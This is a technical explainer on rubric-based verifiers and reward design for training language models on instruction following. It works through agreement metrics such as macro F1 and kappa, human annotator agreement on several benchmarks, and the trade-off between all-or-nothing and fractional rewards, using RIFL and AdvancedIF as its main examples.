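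The score for the reasons is average precision, a search-engine measure that is higher when good results are nearer the top. Suppose a person gave two reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match the person's. The share of listed reasons that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, which averages to 0.83. If the matches came second and third, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58.

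Other groups have a language model assess the judge's reasons. In *R-Align* (2026), the model identifies the points that decided the human expert's judgement and checks whether the judge's explanation rests on the same ones. If it doesn't, a correct verdict may have been a lucky guess. *EnGRICH* (2026) scores judges' critiques to compare several training methods on a set of response pairs with human feedback. GPT-5.5 turns the feedback into a checklist of three to seven points and matches them one to one with the claims in the judge's critique. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of points and claims. A critique with five claims that covers three of a person's four points would score 6/9, or 0.67.

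Lucky guesses are probably a bigger problem for these judges than for a rubric verifier, because there are many possible reasons to prefer one response to another but far fewer to decide that a header lacks italics. Grading the verifier's reasons would matter more for broad criteria, such as whether an invitation sounds like a friendly dragon. But it would again require a model to grade them, and that model can make mistakes. RIFL doesn't need a model for this step because it only compares "Yes" and "No" answers.

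### Verifiers without expert verdicts

The easiest verifier to build is an existing model with a good prompt, and some researchers prefer it to a trained one. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that training a judge can teach it shortcuts specific to the dataset and erode its general ability to evaluate. They leave the judge unmodified and instead write guidelines for how it should compose criteria for a given pair of responses. The judge compares the pair on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average of the scores. If users complain about a kind of mistake, the developer can edit the guidelines instead of retraining the model.

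Jia and colleagues report that their system outperformed trained judges on four benchmarks. The system still depends on human judgement, because an automated search tested each draft of its general guidelines on about 2,000 pairs with human preference labels. The judge in that search had 235 billion parameters, which suggests that the method relies on a capable model. Results from He and colleagues also suggest that the model's capability matters. Training made a large difference to Maverick, but Gemini 3.0 Pro, with no training for the task, agreed with the experts slightly more often than the trained verifier did.

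A small verifier can also be trained on a stronger model's verdicts. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed a verifier fast enough to check large numbers of responses during training. They had Qwen3-32B check pairs of responses from 2,000 examples in the OpenRubrics dataset, which come with rubrics and a label for the preferred response. They discarded any set of verdicts that contradicted the label and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on the rest. Its accuracy on 1,500 other pairs rose from 86.3% to 93.2%.

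These figures aren't comparable with RIFL's, because OpenRubrics supplies preferences between whole responses, not expert verdicts on individual criteria. The filter also relies on these preferences, so it can miss errors on individual criteria. If the large model overlooks plain bold headers in both responses, each total rises by one and the preferred response still scores higher, so the filter keeps both errors as training data. The small model then learns to overlook the headers too. An expert's verdict on the header criterion would have exposed the mistake.

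For a fixed set of criteria, a verifier may not need to write an explanation. The chemistry exam that Rao and Callison-Burch used had 27 criteria across four questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% when its prompt included five marked answers. Earlier researchers had reached 86.8% by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a far smaller model that outputs only a label. RoBERTa had the advantage of training on answers to the same four questions. RIFL's verifier gets a new rubric with every prompt, so this result is not a good guide to how a labels-only version of it would perform.

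### One call or many

He and colleagues write that the verifier checks each criterion separately, but the prompt they print contains the entire rubric. Most likely, the verifier gives a separate verdict on each criterion within a single call. The prompt also doesn't mention justifications, although the "answer" for each criterion could follow the format of the annotators' entries, with the reason first and then "Yes" or "No".

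Yu and colleagues also check the whole rubric in one call, for speed. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion and instruct the model to ignore the response's overall quality. They cite research in which judges assessed several qualities at once and one verdict influenced another. In the Ozarks example, six obvious passes might make a judge more likely to pass the headers, or the header error might make it more likely to fail the other criteria. None of their experiments isolates the effect of separate calls, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

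The condensed prompt that Rao and Callison-Burch publish asks for the verdict first and then a short explanation, whereas RIFL's annotated examples put the reason first. An explanation given after the verdict can help a person audit the result, but it comes too late to influence the verdict.

Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more because the model has to reread the conversation each time. If a conversation and its response take up 3,000 tokens and the rubric has ten criteria, one call reads a little over 3,000 tokens and ten calls read over 30,000. Storing the processed conversation between calls reduces the added cost. Using several judges multiplies the calls again, so three judges and seven criteria require 21 calls per response. The extra calls seem a poor use of money on the available evidence. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on synthetic chatbot conversations, repeating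 the same judge three or five times raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's.

Judging each criterion in a separate call can still be affordable in a small experiment. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on single-turn AdvancedIF prompts for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each. The 12,800 responses, at an average of 7.44 criteria each, required roughly 95,000 calls to the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They put the total cost of these calls at about $12. The cost depends heavily on the model and how much it reasons. In a demonstration of the same software, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a medium reasoning setting cost $0.09 for 55 verdicts. At that rate, the 95,000 calls would have cost about $156.

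## How is agreement with annotators measured, and what does an F1 of 0.728 mean?

He et al. tested their verifier on expert-labelled responses held out from its training. Its macro F1 score for agreement with the experts was 0.728, compared with 0.515 for Llama 4 Maverick before training. These scores are not percentages of correct verdicts. The improvement is much smaller in the paper's appendix, which scores the same models criterion by criterion.

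### From four counts to one score

Agreement on yes/no verdicts comes down to four counts, usually laid out as a confusion table. Suppose an expert and a verifier both check the same 100 criteria:

| | Verifier says YES | Verifier says NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says YES | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Expert says NO | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The verifier and the annotators agree on 86 of the 100 criteria (74 + 12), so the verifier's accuracy is 0.86. The 8 in the second row are false positives, criteria that the verifier marked as met although the response didn't meet them. The 6 in the first row are false negatives, criteria that the response met but the verifier marked as unmet.

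Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a verifier that approved everything would still score 0.80. Precision and recall for the NO verdicts are more informative. Of the verifier's 18 NO verdicts, 12 are right, so precision is 0.67. It finds 12 of the 20 real failures, so recall is 0.60. The F1 score combines them as it did for the rubric generator, and it can also be calculated directly from the counts:

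$$F_1(\text{NO})=\frac{2c}{2c+e}$$

where c is the number of correct NO verdicts and e is the number of errors of both kinds. This gives 24/38, or 0.63. The same formula with the 74 correct YES verdicts gives 148/162, or 0.91. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.77. The verifier that approves everything gets 0.89 for YES and 0 for NO, so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

Macro F1 is never higher than accuracy. The two are equal when the correct verdicts split evenly between YES and NO, and macro F1 falls further below accuracy as the split becomes more lopsided.

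Cohen's kappa (κ) deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. In the example, the expert says YES to 80% of the criteria and the verifier to 82%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say YES 65.6% of the time and both would say NO 3.6% of the time, so they would still agree on 69.2%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the verifier achieves:

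$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.86-0.692}{1-0.692}\approx 0.55$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. This is the measure that fell to zero in Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry example, despite high accuracy.

Macro F1 equals (1 + κ)/2 when both graders say YES equally often, and is lower otherwise. A kappa of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a macro F1 of at most 0.75. A grader who guesses at random, but says YES as often as the experts do, has a kappa of about 0 and so a macro F1 of about 0.5.

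### Scores for whole prompts

The main text of the ACL paper gives these scores, which it describes as prompt-level macro F1:

| Model | Prompt-level macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| Maverick after imitation | 0.656 |
| Maverick after imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.716 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.740 |

The rise in F1 from 0.515 to 0.728 is often quoted as a 41% improvement, which is the relative increase (0.213 divided by 0.515). That percentage is hard to interpret because a useless grader can score around 0.5. In absolute terms, F1 rose by 21 points, and about two thirds of that gain came during the imitation stage.

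The trained verifier's lead over o3-mini, the benchmark's default judge, is also less certain than it looks. In the preprint, He and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.723 for o3-mini and called the two models "on par". The ACL version lowers that score to 0.706 without explanation and leaves the three Maverick scores unchanged, so the lead grew from 0.5 points to 2.2. Neither version gives the number of prompts in the validation set. If there were 500, a score of this size would typically vary by about two points by chance.

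### Scores for single criteria

The appendix to the ACL paper reports the same models' scores on individual criteria. The last column below is calculated from the published scores, as explained under the table, and isn't in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | YES F1 | NO F1 | Failures found per 1,000 criteria (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick, untrained | 0.846 | 0.707 | 0.909 | 0.506 | 79 |
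| After imitation | 0.836 | 0.718 | 0.900 | 0.535 | 94 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.848 | 0.748 | 0.906 | 0.591 | 110 |
| o3-mini | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.916 | 0.633 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.872 | 0.799 | 0.920 | 0.679 | 135 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.876 | 0.804 | 0.923 | 0.685 | 135 |

Training raised accuracy only from 0.846 to 0.848. Macro F1 rose by 4 points, compared with 21 at the prompt level, and all of the gain came from the NO verdicts. o3-mini scores lower than the trained verifier in the first table but higher in every column of this one.

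The published scores are enough to work out how many failures each model found. Let e be the share of criteria that a model gets wrong, which is 1 minus its accuracy, and let c be the share on which it correctly says NO. Solving the F1 formula for c gives

$$c=\frac{F_1(\text{NO})\cdot e}{2\,\big(1-F_1(\text{NO})\big)}$$

For untrained Maverick, this is (0.506 × 0.154)/(2 × 0.494), or about 7.9% of all criteria. For the trained verifier, it is (0.591 × 0.152)/(2 × 0.409), or about 11.0%. Training increased the number of failures found by about 40%. The published scores have only three decimals, so these percentages could be off by about a tenth of a point.

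The appendix doesn't report how many criteria the responses actually failed, but the scores set limits on that number. The best model found failures on about 13% of criteria, so the true failure rate is at least that high. Untrained Maverick found failures on 7.9% of criteria and made errors on 15.4%, so the true rate is at most about 23%, which would require every error to be a missed failure. A verifier that always answered YES would therefore be right between 77% and 86% of the time. The trained verifier's accuracy of 0.848 falls inside this range, so it may be no more accurate than always answering YES. Its macro F1 is far better, because always answering YES would score less than 0.47.

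To fill in the rest of the confusion table, suppose that 18% of the criteria were real failures, which is near the middle of the range. Out of 1,000 criteria, the counts would be:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 79 | 110 |
| Failures missed (false positives) | 101 | 70 |
| False alarms | 53 | 82 |
| Met criteria approved | 767 | 738 |

A different assumed failure rate would change the last three rows by the same amount in both columns, so the difference between the columns doesn't depend on the assumption. Per 1,000 criteria, training removed about 31 false positives and added about 29 false alarms. The verifier became stricter but made almost as many mistakes as before.

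This change could still be useful. If rewarding a response that broke an instruction harms training more than withholding the reward from a good one, then replacing the first kind of error with the second is an improvement, even though accuracy stays the same.

After imitation training, the verifier caught about 15 more failures per 1,000 criteria but raised about 25 more false alarms, so accuracy fell by a point. After reinforcement learning, it caught roughly another 15 failures with only about 4 more false alarms, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. This second stage rewarded the verifier for matching the experts' labels, which is close to rewarding accuracy. Prompt-level scores, by contrast, rose twice as much during imitation as during reinforcement learning.

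By the same arithmetic, o3-mini found about 7 more failures per 1,000 criteria than the trained Maverick verifier and raised 8 or 9 fewer false alarms. Gemini 3.0 Pro found about 25 more failures than the trained verifier, also with slightly fewer false alarms. On these figures alone, a developer would prefer either model to the trained Maverick, although a model that the developer runs itself may be cheaper during training.

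### Which prompts count as correct?

The two tables are hard to reconcile, partly because it isn't clear what the prompt-level score measures. He et al. call it "intentionally strict" and say a prompt counts as correct only if the judge gets every criterion right. Taken literally, 0.728 would mean the trained verifier made no mistakes on 72.8% of the prompts.

That would be surprising for a verifier with an accuracy of 0.848 on single criteria. If a rubric has seven criteria and errors are independent, the verifier gets all seven right with probability 0.848⁷, or about 31%. For o3-mini the probability is about 36%, far below 0.706.

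Errors probably aren't independent, because a long or confusing response can cause several at once. But the clustering would have to be extreme for 72.8% of rubrics to have no errors. The trained verifier averages 1.06 errors per seven-criterion rubric, so the remaining rubrics would average 3.9 errors each, more than half of their criteria. Untrained Maverick makes almost the same number of errors, 1.08 per rubric, but they would be spread over 48.5% of the rubrics, with an average of only 2.2 in each. It's difficult to see why training would leave the number of errors nearly unchanged but concentrate them in about half as many rubrics.

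The literal description also doesn't produce an F1 score, because it gives the share of prompts with no mistakes, which is a kind of accuracy. F1 compares YES and NO verdicts.

More likely, the score uses the overall YES or NO that the verifier gives for each prompt after judging the individual criteria. The experts' overall verdict would be YES if they marked every criterion as met and NO otherwise, and macro F1 would compare the two sets of verdicts. A verifier could then get a prompt right for the wrong reason, for example by missing the plain bold headers in the Ozarks response but wrongly failing it on the order of the hikes.

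The criterion-level scores allow a rough test of this interpretation. Suppose again that 18% of criteria fail, that each rubric has seven and that everything is independent from one criterion to the next. The expected prompt-level macro F1 can then be worked out from each model's confusion table:

| Model | Expected | Published |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.72 | 0.740 |
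| Maverick after training | 0.67 | 0.728 |
| Maverick, untrained | 0.64 | 0.515 |

The estimates are close for the two outside models and roughly right for the trained verifier. Untrained Maverick did much worse than expected, possibly because the overall verdict is a separate answer, so a model can mark a criterion as failed and still conclude that the response satisfies the rubric. Training may have corrected this, which would help explain why the prompt-level score rose so much more than the criterion-level score.

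A third possibility is that the group calculated macro F1 within each rubric and then averaged over prompts, which would fit the preprint's description of the metric as an "average F1 score". On the Ozarks rubric, a verifier that approved everything would get an F1 of 12/13 for YES and 0 for NO, or 0.46 on average. A lenient model would therefore do badly, as untrained Maverick did. But when a response meets every criterion, there are no failures to find, so the NO score depends on an arbitrary convention. The published figures can't rule out this method.

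If the score compares overall verdicts, the trained verifier reached the right verdict on at least 72.8% of prompts, because macro F1 can't exceed accuracy. RIFL's default reward depends on the same verdict, so up to 27% of the rewards on similar responses would be wrong. With untrained Maverick as the verifier, up to 48.5% would be wrong.

### How often do people agree with each other?

Even a perfect verifier wouldn't score 1.0 if the experts' labels contain mistakes or depend on judgement. Developers therefore often ask two people to grade the same criteria and compare the verifier's score with how well the two people agree with each other. He et al. report no such comparison for AdvancedIF.

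Macro F1 works well for measuring agreement between two people because the score is the same whichever person's labels count as correct. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, treats one physician's labels as correct and the other's as predictions, and notes that swapping them gives the same score.

However, a verifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose two annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of criteria. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. A verifier that was always right would agree with each of them 90% of the time. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria with identical wording, with a kappa of 0.512 and a macro F1 of 0.756. After a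 further review settled their disagreements, the final labels agreed better with each physician than the physicians did with each other, at 0.858 and 0.898.

HealthBench includes an unusually large test of graders. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated medical summaries, physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 responses, using 34 criteria shared across conversations. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against those grades was 0.709 in the original test and 0.707 when the study repeated the test on a sample of 3,000.

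This may be close to the best achievable score. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that macro F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. It attributes the grader's 0.709 mainly to this disagreement, which affects about 22.5% of cases, rather than to weakness in the model. This explanation is reasonable, but similar scores don't prove that the grader makes mistakes only where physicians disagree. On the 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with HealthBench's grader test, models scored 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians scored 0.728 with each other. The physicians' score matches RIFL's by coincidence, since it refers to single criteria.

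Results are less consistent for professional work outside medicine. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) contains 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 19,356 expert-written criteria. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several models graded responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025), people with doctorates, MBAs or similar experience wrote criteria for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Two other experts in the same field then regraded 1,127 response-criterion pairs.

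| Test | Agreement between people | Agreement of judges with people (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 0.57–0.73, by theme | GPT-4.1: 0.709 |
| PRBench | Macro F1 0.813, κ 0.589 | GPT-4.1: 0.802; o4-mini: 0.801; Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.765 |
| ProfBench | Fleiss' κ 0.912 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.792; GPT-4.1: 0.763; Llama 4 Maverick: 0.724 |
| AdvancedIF | Not reported | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 0.804; trained verifier: 0.748 |

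In PRBench, the best judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The judges' kappas were slightly higher, at 0.603 and 0.605, compared with 0.589 between experts. The experts' kappa and macro F1 are slightly inconsistent, since a kappa of 0.589 implies a macro F1 of at most 0.795 on the same verdicts. The two figures may come from different subsets or averaging methods, but either one supports the same conclusion.

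The gap is much wider in ProfBench. Its Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, is 0.912, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.96. The best judge was about 16 points lower, so human disagreement can't account for most of its errors. ProfBench's criteria may be easier for people to apply. Reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage, and many check for one specific statement, such as that a breach of a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The judges also had limited information, because Wang and colleagues didn't show them the original task.

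PRBench also put its criteria through quality checks and required writers to make each one objective and limited to a single point. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but agreeing that a criterion is valid is different from agreeing on whether a response meets it. Two lawyers may both think that an answer should explain the main risk of a merger and still disagree about whether a given paragraph does so.

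It isn't clear which of these benchmarks AdvancedIF most resembles. Careful annotators should rarely disagree about the number of hikes or the format of the times, but deciding whether an invitation sounds like a friendly dragon is more like a judgement in HealthBench. If AdvancedIF's annotators agree at PRBench's level, a macro F1 of 0.748 isn't far from human performance. If they agree at ProfBench's level, most of the verifier's errors are real mistakes rather than the result of annotator disagreement. In either case, the trained verifier hasn't reached the highest score the labels allow, because Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.804 on the same labels.

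Agreement may also vary widely between the models being graded, which a single number for the whole benchmark doesn't show. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded the same responses. Macro F1 was below 0.6 in about 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in about 28% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement measured on one model's responses may therefore not hold for another's, or for a policy's responses as they change during training.

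Models also disagree with each other. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports against 931 expert-written criteria, the two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. A similar breakdown for AdvancedIF would show whether the verifier errs mostly on criteria that people also find difficult.

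A fair comparison between a verifier and a person needs at least three graders. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade each criterion independently and compared the automated grader with their majority vote. It then scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth breaking ties. It considered the automated grader acceptable if its macro F1 was no lower than the bottom quarter of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error included their average. He and colleagues could apply this method to a few hundred criteria from their validation set for a small fraction of what the original labels cost.

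### Testing judges on AdvancedIF's criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on items that each contain a single criterion. Of its 3,486 items, 2,244 use prompts and criteria from AdvancedIF. The responses come from a range of open models, and the failures are real mistakes by those models.

Models produced most of the labels. Four judges first checked each complete rubric, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the judges agreed. The judges then checked the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the Easy set. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and decided, and the criterion went into the Hard set only if the two models agreed.

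On this test, o3-mini's macro F1 was 87.0% on the Easy set and 62.0% on the Hard set, and its 0.775 on He and colleagues' validation set falls between the two. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the Hard set, with a balanced accuracy of 56.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for YES and the recall for NO, so random guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest macro F1, 79.5%, just ahead of o3 at 79.1%, although o3 had an advantage because it helped set the labels.

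The Hard score for o3-mini may be unreliable. It averages four categories, and o3-mini's two published scores for system prompts match Qwen3-235B's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.

When two people checked 160 items, their agreed verdicts matched the labels on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.702. A judge that always agreed with them would therefore match only about 85% of the labels. The test is also harder than ordinary grading, because the first step removed the criteria that all four judges found easy to agree on, so its scores are better for comparing judges than for estimating how often one would be wrong during training.

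Pan and colleagues found that small models did badly even on the Easy set, where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had balanced accuracies of about 65% and 64%. They warn that verifiers of this size could give noisy or misleading rewards. They also found that judges did better when they assessed one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric, and when they reasoned explicitly. RIFL's verifier appears to receive the whole rubric in a single call, so checking each criterion separately might improve its verdicts without further training.

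## How should the verdicts be combined into one reward?

RIFL turns the verifier's verdicts into an all-or-nothing reward, while most other groups give partial credit. The choice affects which responses the policy learns to produce and whether it learns anything from a prompt.

### The formulas

Let v_i be 1 if the verifier judges criterion i met and 0 if it doesn't, for a rubric of d criteria. The all-or-nothing and fractional rewards are

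$$R_{\text{all}}=\prod_{i=1}^{d}v_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{frac}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}v_i$$

The hybrid reward that He and colleagues tested is the average of the two. A weighted reward lets some criteria count for more:

$$R_{\text{w}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word each pitfall positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. The wording has to match the sign of the weight. One medical rubric in their paper gives a weight of −1 to the pitfall "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. A weight of +0.9 would reward the omission.

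Crediting avoided mistakes has a drawback, because a blank response avoids them all. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a formula that removes this free credit:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i-B}{\sum_i w_i-B}$$

B is the combined weight of the pitfalls. A response that avoids every pitfall but does nothing else gets 0, and one that falls into a pitfall can score below 0.

The earlier Ozarks response, with verdicts (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), shows how much the reward can differ between these rules. For the weighted versions, suppose that the criteria on the number of hikes and the two replaced trails are essential, the one on header format is optional, and the other four are important, so the weights add up to 5.1. The rubric has no pitfalls, so the table also shows the rewards if it had an eighth criterion against inventing trails, with a weight of 0.9, and the response broke it.

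| Rule | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | One verdict is 0 | 0 |
| Fractional | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Hybrid | ½ × 0 + ½ × 6/7 | 0.43 |
| Weighted, headers optional | 4.8/5.1 | 0.94 |
| Weighted, headers essential | 4.8/5.8 | 0.83 |
| Weighted, with an invented trail | 4.8/6.0 | 0.80 |
| The same, with *MetaRubric*'s formula | (4.8 − 0.9)/5.1 | 0.76 |

Instead of using a formula, the verifier can give an overall rating from 1 to 10, as it did when Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with generated ones. The verifier sees the category labels but decides how much weight to give each criterion. The group calls this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Because no formula links the rating to the seven verdicts, if the verifier gave the Ozarks response an 8 or a 9, nobody could check which criterion lowered the rating.

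Several papers use rules between all-or-nothing and simple partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the three Ozarks criteria about headers and times formed one group, the response would lose credit for all three because its headers are plain bold, and its reward would be 4/7, or 0.57.

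### What GRPO does with the rewards

Many of these experiments train the policy with GRPO, which compares each reward with the others in its group, as in the earlier verifier example. For a group of G responses, the result for response i is its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

Here R_i is the response's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward and s_R is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less so. The quantity it tries to increase is

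$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the current probability of token t in response o_i divided by its probability when the policy generated it. Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a good paragraph in a failed response becomes less probable along with the badly formatted headers.

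When all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded, the policy learns nothing from them. Each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and in practice the software sets the advantages to 0.

Suppose eight responses to the Ozarks prompt meet 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 of the seven criteria. All-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Fractional reward gives them advantages of −2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which favour the responses that met the most criteria.

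The comparison changes if one of the responses with six criteria meets all seven instead:

| Criteria met | Responses | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.38 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.38 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.96 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.38 | −1.82 | −0.95 |

Fractional reward now makes the two responses that broke one instruction more probable, even though the group contains a perfect response. All-or-nothing reward makes them less probable, but it gives them the same reward as the response that broke four. Which reward is better depends on how often the policy produces a perfect response.

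### How often does a group contain a success?

If a policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all seven with probability 0.8⁷. The chance that a group of 16 responses contains no success is then (1 − 0.8⁷)¹⁶. The same calculation for a rubric of 20 criteria gives a very different result:

| Criteria in rubric | Full success | Groups of 16 with no success |
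|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 2% |
| 20 | 1% | 83% |

With 20 criteria, all-or-nothing reward would waste about five groups in six, because all 16 responses in those groups would get the same reward. This would almost never happen with fractional reward, since all 16 would have to meet exactly the same number of criteria.

Real failures aren't independent, which weakens the case for partial credit. A policy may meet six of the Ozarks criteria every time but always fail the seventh by writing plain bold headers. Every response then gets 0 under all-or-nothing reward and 6/7 under fractional reward, and because the scores within the group are identical, neither reward provides a training signal. Partial credit can help only with criteria that some responses in the group meet and others don't.

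All-or-nothing reward also has an advantage that the table doesn't show: if the criteria are independent, it gives the most credit for improving the one the policy meets least often. Its expected value is then the product of the probabilities of meeting each criterion, so the gain from a small increase in one probability is proportional to the product of the others. Suppose the policy meets six criteria 95% of the time and the header criterion 30% of the time. A small improvement in the headers then raises the expected reward about three times as much as an equal improvement in any other criterion (0.95⁶, or 0.74, against 0.95⁵ × 0.3, or 0.23). Fractional reward gives all seven improvements equal credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* objects to this equal weighting because a policy can meet easy criteria instead of the one that matters.

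Partial credit is also ambiguous, because different responses can get the same score by meeting different criteria. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) points out this problem. For example, an Ozarks response with the wrong headers and one that repeats the rejected trails both get 6/7. The paper uses a second model to predict which tokens are responsible for meeting or breaking each criterion, so training can target the headers themselves. This adds a signal even when every response in the group has the same reward. The paper reports better results than its baselines on instruction following, but the second model introduces its own errors.

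### RIFL's comparison of three rewards

He and colleagues trained Maverick with each of three rewards and tested the results on AdvancedIF. The first row shows the model before training.

| Reward | Complex | Carried context | System prompt | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
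| Hybrid | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

The group concludes that a stricter reward gives the policy more incentive to satisfy the whole rubric. It also suggests that a fractional reward may be noisier, because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria.

The hybrid row contains an error, because its published average is 55.7% but its three category scores average 52.8%. The published average is identical to the score for complex prompts, so one may be a copy of the other. If the category scores are right, hybrid reward did slightly worse than fractional reward, and the results no longer follow the order from strict to lenient. If the average is right, the score for complex prompts should be 64.3%.

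The fractional row is also odd, because fractional reward beats all-or-nothing reward by 8 points on carried context but leaves the model almost 11 points worse on complex prompts than it was before training. Every other model He and colleagues tested scored higher on complex prompts than on carried context. Swapping the fractional row's figures for these two categories would restore that pattern without changing the average. With both corrections, hybrid reward would fall between the other two on carried context and system prompts, and all three would be within about two points of each other on complex prompts. This is only a guess, but two misprints seem more likely than a reward that helps one category so much and hurts another so much.

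All-or-nothing reward has the highest average either way, but the evidence for it is limited. The group's main results come from single training runs, and it reports no repeats of this comparison. Chance variation in the test prompts alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 4.5-point lead over fractional reward is probably too large to be explained by this variation, but training with a different random seed could also shift the scores by an unknown amount.

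The test also favours all-or-nothing reward, because AdvancedIF scores responses by the same rule. A policy trained with fractional reward might meet more criteria overall and still have fewer perfect responses. He and colleagues could check this by reporting the share of criteria each model met. But the strict score is right for a user who needs every instruction followed.

Another reason a strict reward suited RIFL is that untrained Maverick already met the whole rubric on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts. If the training prompts were similar, many groups would have contained both successes and failures.

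### Evidence for partial credit

Surge AI trained a much weaker policy on much longer rubrics. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen model met 57.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts before training, and the median rubric had 19 criteria. If failures were independent, the model would have met all 19 about once in 30,000 attempts, so all-or-nothing reward would have been nearly useless. Fractional reward can distinguish a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria from one that meets 15. The dataset's paper, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), also gives a formula with bonus and penalty criteria, but this run treated all criteria as required and used the fraction met. The trained model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, so fractional reward can improve results on a strict benchmark, but Surge did not train a copy with all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

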